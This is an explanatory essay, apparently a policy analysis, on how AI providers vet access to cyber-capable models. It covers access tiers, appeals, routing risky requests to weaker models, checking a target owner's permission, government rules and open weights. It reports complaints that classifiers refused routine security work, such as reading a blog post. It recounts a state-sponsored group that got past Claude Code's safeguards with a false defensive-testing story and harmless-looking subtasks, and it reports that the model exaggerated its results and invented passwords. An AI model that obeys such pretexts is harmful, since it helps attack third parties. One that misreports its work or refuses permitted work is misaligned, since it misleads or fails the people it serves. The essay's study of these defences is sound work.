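Anthropic's approval initially covers only an organisation's own systems, so a firm that tests clients' systems needs a second approval for a "managed service", in which its staff operate the model and clients receive only finished work. Anthropic also considers products that customers can't direct, but only for defensive work. It doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

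This restriction would prevent the company behind Ferret from building its agent on a Claude model with relaxed safeguards and letting hotels direct it at their own networks. The company would have to employ the operators itself. OpenAI similarly forbids approved organisations from extending Daybreak to their customers, and refers such companies to a separate partner programme. Such restrictions are inconvenient, but they mean the provider has vetted the organisation whose staff instruct the agent.

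### When a provider refuses

Anthropic aims to decide on Defense Access within two days and on Red Team Access within two weeks, though high demand has made the Red Team wait longer. An organisation can use a lower tier while Anthropic considers its application for the higher one. Refused applicants can reapply after seven days.

In the July 2026 version of its rules, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible people by mistake and offered them an appeal form. It now tells them to reapply, preferably with better evidence. Customers can still appeal a ban on their whole account.

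OpenAI gives refused individuals less recourse. Its support staff can't override a decision or explain the checks behind it, although the system offers some people another attempt. In a thread on OpenAI's forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, one applicant was told that retries and appeals weren't available. That thread uses the programme's older name, and the rules on retries seem to have loosened since.

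Some secrecy is reasonable because an impostor who learns exactly which document failed can forge a better one. But a company could keep its checking methods secret and still tell an honest tester that it couldn't confirm her employer.

Companies can also end access after granting it. Anthropic may narrow or withdraw it at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's terms let it suspend access whenever it considers this necessary for safety or for its business. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from a British defence think tank, accepts that there are good reasons for tiers but asks who sets them, on what published criteria, and what recourse people have if they are denied access. The companies now publish many of their criteria but have done less about recourse.

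### Sending risky requests to a weaker model

People without special access can still use Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, whose classifiers send requests for exploits or attack tools to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* explains that the user sees a notice, and that the weaker model handles the rest of the conversation unless the user switches back. Developers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up this fallback themselves, or the request stops.

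The classifiers can cause problems for a testing agent because they check everything the model reads as well as what the user types. The agent reads thousands of web pages and tool outputs, and if one contains an exploit, the job may switch to a different model partway through or halt. A client who pays for a test by a frontier model should therefore ask which model finished it.

OpenAI has similar arrangements. It runs extra safety checks on some cybersecurity requests and offers the user a faster, less capable model while they wait. It may also limit an account's access while it reviews the account's activity, and concedes that this sometimes affects legitimate researchers.

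Routing's big advantage over vetting is that the provider doesn't need to know who the user is. But it can block honest users whose work resembles an attack. For Fable 5, Anthropic widened its "safety margin", the range of harmless requests it blocks as a precaution. When the model came out, SC Media reported complaints from well-known researchers. Valentina Palmiotti, who leads offensive research at IBM's X-Force, said that the model refused even to read a blog post connected to security. Matt Suiche said that asking for "secure code" was enough to trigger a block. These are anecdotes from the first days of one model, and Anthropic has changed its classifiers several times since, but they illustrate how a wide margin can disrupt legitimate work.

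### A claim of permission

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations. The attackers told the model that they worked for a legitimate cybersecurity company and were doing defensive testing. They also divided the attack into small technical tasks that looked harmless on their own. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at only a handful of decisions in each campaign.

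A few of the break-ins succeeded. Claude also exaggerated its results and sometimes invented passwords, so the attackers had to check its work. This account comes from Anthropic, and outside researchers complained that it gave few technical details they could verify. There is little reason to doubt the part about the false story, though, since telling one takes almost no effort.

The group needed only to claim it was doing security testing because Anthropic sold Claude Code to almost anyone. Under the current rules, a customer who wants help with exploits has to support that claim with documents. But the documents are about the customer, while permission has to come from the target's owner, who usually has no account with the provider.

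Anthropic asks an in-house testing team to confirm that somebody with authority over the systems approves each test in advance, but this confirmation comes from the applicant. OpenAI relies on a contract, included in its application form (*Prašyti patikimos prieigos kibernetiniam saugumui* in the Lithuanian version). The customer guarantees that its answers are true, promises to test only with authorisation, and agrees to cover OpenAI's costs if a breach of the terms leads to a claim. These terms give a real company a strong reason to be careful, but not a foreign intelligence service that has set up a false company to get access, because it won't pay those costs.

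Before a test starts, a provider could ask for better proof by requiring the owner to place a random code on the website, as companies that issue website security certificates already do. This would work well for the hotel's booking site but badly for a test inside a company's network, where the target may appear in the agent's commands only as an address such as 10.0.0.5, which many unrelated networks also use. And an attacker who already controls part of a website could place the code there.

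Calling the owner would settle more cases, as long as the provider looked up the number itself. But calls would be slow and expensive, and the person who answers might not have authority over everything in scope, as the two testers in the Iowa courthouse discovered. Calling seems reasonable for tests of power stations, but it is hard to imagine for every small website.

The provider therefore has to judge most users by what they do after it gives them access. Anthropic detected the Chinese group through suspicious activity in September 2025, banned accounts as it identified them and spent ten days working out the extent of the campaign. An approved tester would be expected to attack one company for a week, but one who moves between 30 unrelated organisations in different countries could be working for a busy consultancy or an intelligence service, so the provider has good reason to ask for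 the contracts with those organisations.

### How many honest testers would a good check refuse?

The following numbers are invented. Suppose 100,000 people apply for access and 100 of them are malicious. The provider's check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly refuses 5% of the honest ones. The provider therefore admits 10 malicious applicants and turns away 4,995 honest ones.

About 98% of the 5,085 people refused are honest. The check refuses a much larger share of attackers than of honest applicants, but there are 999 honest applicants for every malicious one. It still makes attackers much rarer among the people the provider has to monitor, cutting them from one in 1,000 applicants to about one in 9,500 approved users. A provider that looked only at its refusals might miss this and think the check was useless.

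Now suppose that everyone who fails can apply once more, and that the second result doesn't depend on the first.

| | No check | One attempt | Two attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers admitted | 100 | 10 | 19 |
| Honest testers refused | 0 | 4,995 | 250 |

The second attempt admits about 4,745 honest testers who failed the first, along with nine more attackers. In practice the two results wouldn't be independent. A tester without a certificate will probably fail twice for the same reason, while an attacker who was careless the first time may come back better prepared. An appeal in which a person reviews new evidence should therefore work better than repeating the same check.

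The ten attackers who get through in the example are also likely to be the most skilled and best funded, so stopping 90% of attackers may prevent much less than 90% of the harm. But a ransomware gang that has to spend months building a false identity can lose it within hours if the provider detects the first attack through monitoring.

Neither company appears to have published error rates for its checks. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says only that the measures "are not expected to prevent all potential misuse" and that they reduce the risk alongside its other safeguards. It would be useful to know at least how many applicants each company refuses and how many of those it later accepts.

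### What governments have proposed

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, created the voluntary scheme for showing new models to the US government before release. The government sees them before other "trusted partners" do. A classified threshold determines which models the scheme covers. Krikorian notes that the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing.

Early access to a model could help the government find dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before release. But the order doesn't specify how developers should vet customers or give testing firms any right to access. RUSI's main objection is that outsiders can't see the criteria. Foreign governments also have to wait longer than the US government for models that their own power companies and banks may depend on.

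Krikorian makes a similar complaint about the power to shut a model down. He wants any such decision to have a stated threshold, written reasons, independent checks and a way to contest it. The same requirements would suit the much smaller decision to cut off one security researcher, who currently gets only whatever explanation the company chooses to give.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which the European Commission published in July 2025, addresses customer access more directly. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. The code's chapter on safety and security, which covers the most advanced models, lists cyberattacks among four kinds of risk that developers must always assess. Its examples of safeguards include filtering training data, monitoring requests and answers, limiting access to vetted users,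 and not publishing the weights at first. Anthropic and OpenAI already use most of these safeguards. The code lets developers decide how to vet users.

The code also sets deadlines for reporting serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. A developer has five days after learning that its model was involved in a serious cybersecurity breach, and two days if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure. By comparison, OpenAI told the Australian government about the Medicare break-in 29 days after recording it internally. A report to the AI Office wouldn't necessarily reach the victim, but it would inform someone other than the developer.

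European officials also have legal powers. RUSI points out that Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act let the AI Office demand information and evaluate models itself, under published terms. RUSI is less impressed by the code's promise of "appropriate access" for independent evaluators, because the code doesn't define the phrase.

### What open weights do to vetting

All of these measures depend on someone controlling users' access to the model. Users can download an open-weight model without applying, and no one can withdraw it after release. The value of vetting therefore depends on how far open models trail restricted ones in capability.

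Estimates usually put closed models' lead in hacking ability at a matter of months. RUSI says the gap has narrowed sharply, although closed models kept an advantage on the hardest exploitation problems, and it warns that the evidence for any precise lag is disputed. Anthropic predicted in June 2026 that many other companies would have Mythos-class models within six to 12 months and might release them without safeguards. Six months have now passed since that prediction.

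Anthropic's best models keep improving, so open models could always stay several months behind them and still pass the level that Anthropic thought too dangerous for general release in April 2026. On CyScenarioBench, one of Anthropic's hacking tests, the score rose from 61.7% for Mythos 5.1 to 76.3% for Mythos 5.2. A hospital with old software is at risk if an attacker's model can break in, and a better model elsewhere does little to protect it unless the hospital has used that model.

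Developers of open models can try to keep a model from learning dangerous skills by filtering material about cyberattacks from its training data, as the EU's code suggests. This is one of the few safeguards that remain when users download the weights, because users have no separate filter to delete.

Filtering training data probably can't remove a model's hacking ability altogether, because much of what makes a model good at hacking also makes it good at programming. A model that can follow a large program, notice a wrong assumption and debug its own attempts has much of what it needs to write an exploit. It would keep those skills even if tutorials on attacks were removed, and few programmers would want a model without them.

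An agent may also be able to find some of the missing material on the web while it works, and anyone with the weights can train the model on that material. This training takes some money and expertise, so filtering probably hinders casual criminals more than governments.

### The case for vetting

The best argument for restricted access is that defenders can use the delay to fix flaws. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in their first weeks with Mythos Preview, and once they fix a flaw, a later open model can't exploit it on an updated system. Krikorian, who thinks openness favours defenders, concedes that a restriction can provide "friction and time", but he doesn't regard friction as safety.

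The value of a head start depends on what people do with it. By November, maintainers had patched only about an eighth of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to open-source projects. A six-month head start that produces a long list of known but unfixed flaws improves security much less than the number of discoveries suggests. Anthropic seems to recognise this, since its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announces $35 million in credits for organisations that help to patch open-source software.

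Restricted access can also remain useful after the head start ends. As long as the hosted models are noticeably better, some attackers will use them and risk getting caught, as the Chinese group did in 2025.

### The case against it

Moussouris, writing for Luta Security, compares the restrictions to American controls on encryption in the 1990s. Because the government treated strong encryption as a weapon, browsers and websites used weak versions, which made it easier for criminals to steal data. She fears that overcautious models will likewise leave flaws in place for attackers with other tools. The comparison is imperfect, since a weak browser exposed everyone who used it, while a tester whom Anthropic refuses can switch to another model. But attackers don't apply for approval, and the tester may have to settle for a worse model.

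Small defenders have the most trouble with the application, while a large bank can assign staff to it. Both companies offer individuals only the lower tier. A one-person consultancy that tests village councils' websites needs an accreditation or a CVE credit to get Anthropic's Red Team Access, because it can't meet the alternative requirement of two certified testers. The International Center for Law & Economics' *You Can't Export-Control the Future* argues more generally that American AI policy blurs the line between national security and protecting established companies.

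Location also matters. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* says that the company considers whether a government could force an applicant to hand over its access, and that it is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. Both concerns are reasonable, but they mean that an honest tester can fail vetting because of where she lives, whatever certificates she holds. RUSI expects some countries to respond by relying more on open models, many of them Chinese.

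The companies have tried to reach smaller defenders in other ways. OpenAI is running a pilot with MS-ISAC, which supports American state and local governments, to combine Daybreak access with training. This is probably more useful to a town's water company than an account alone, because many small organisations have no security staff and would gain little from permission to use an agent that writes exploits.

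Anthropic's other approach is to give people the model's results without direct access to the model. Since August, customers on its Enterprise plans have been able to scan their code with Mythos 5 through its Claude Security product. They receive a list of flaws with suggested fixes, but they can't tell Mythos to write an exploit. Anthropic is working with security companies to build the model into their products on the same principle.

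This avoids much of the trouble with vetting, since a customer who can't steer the model has fewer ways to misuse it. Some risk remains, because a list of flaws is useful to an attacker too. Anthropic intends the scanner for code that the customer owns, but anyone can copy an open-source project into their own account, and the copy would look the same whether they meant to fix the flaws or use them. The approach also doesn't replace a penetration test. Reading the hotel's source code won't reveal that an old server is still running with a default password. Finding that still takes an agent that is allowed to try logging in.
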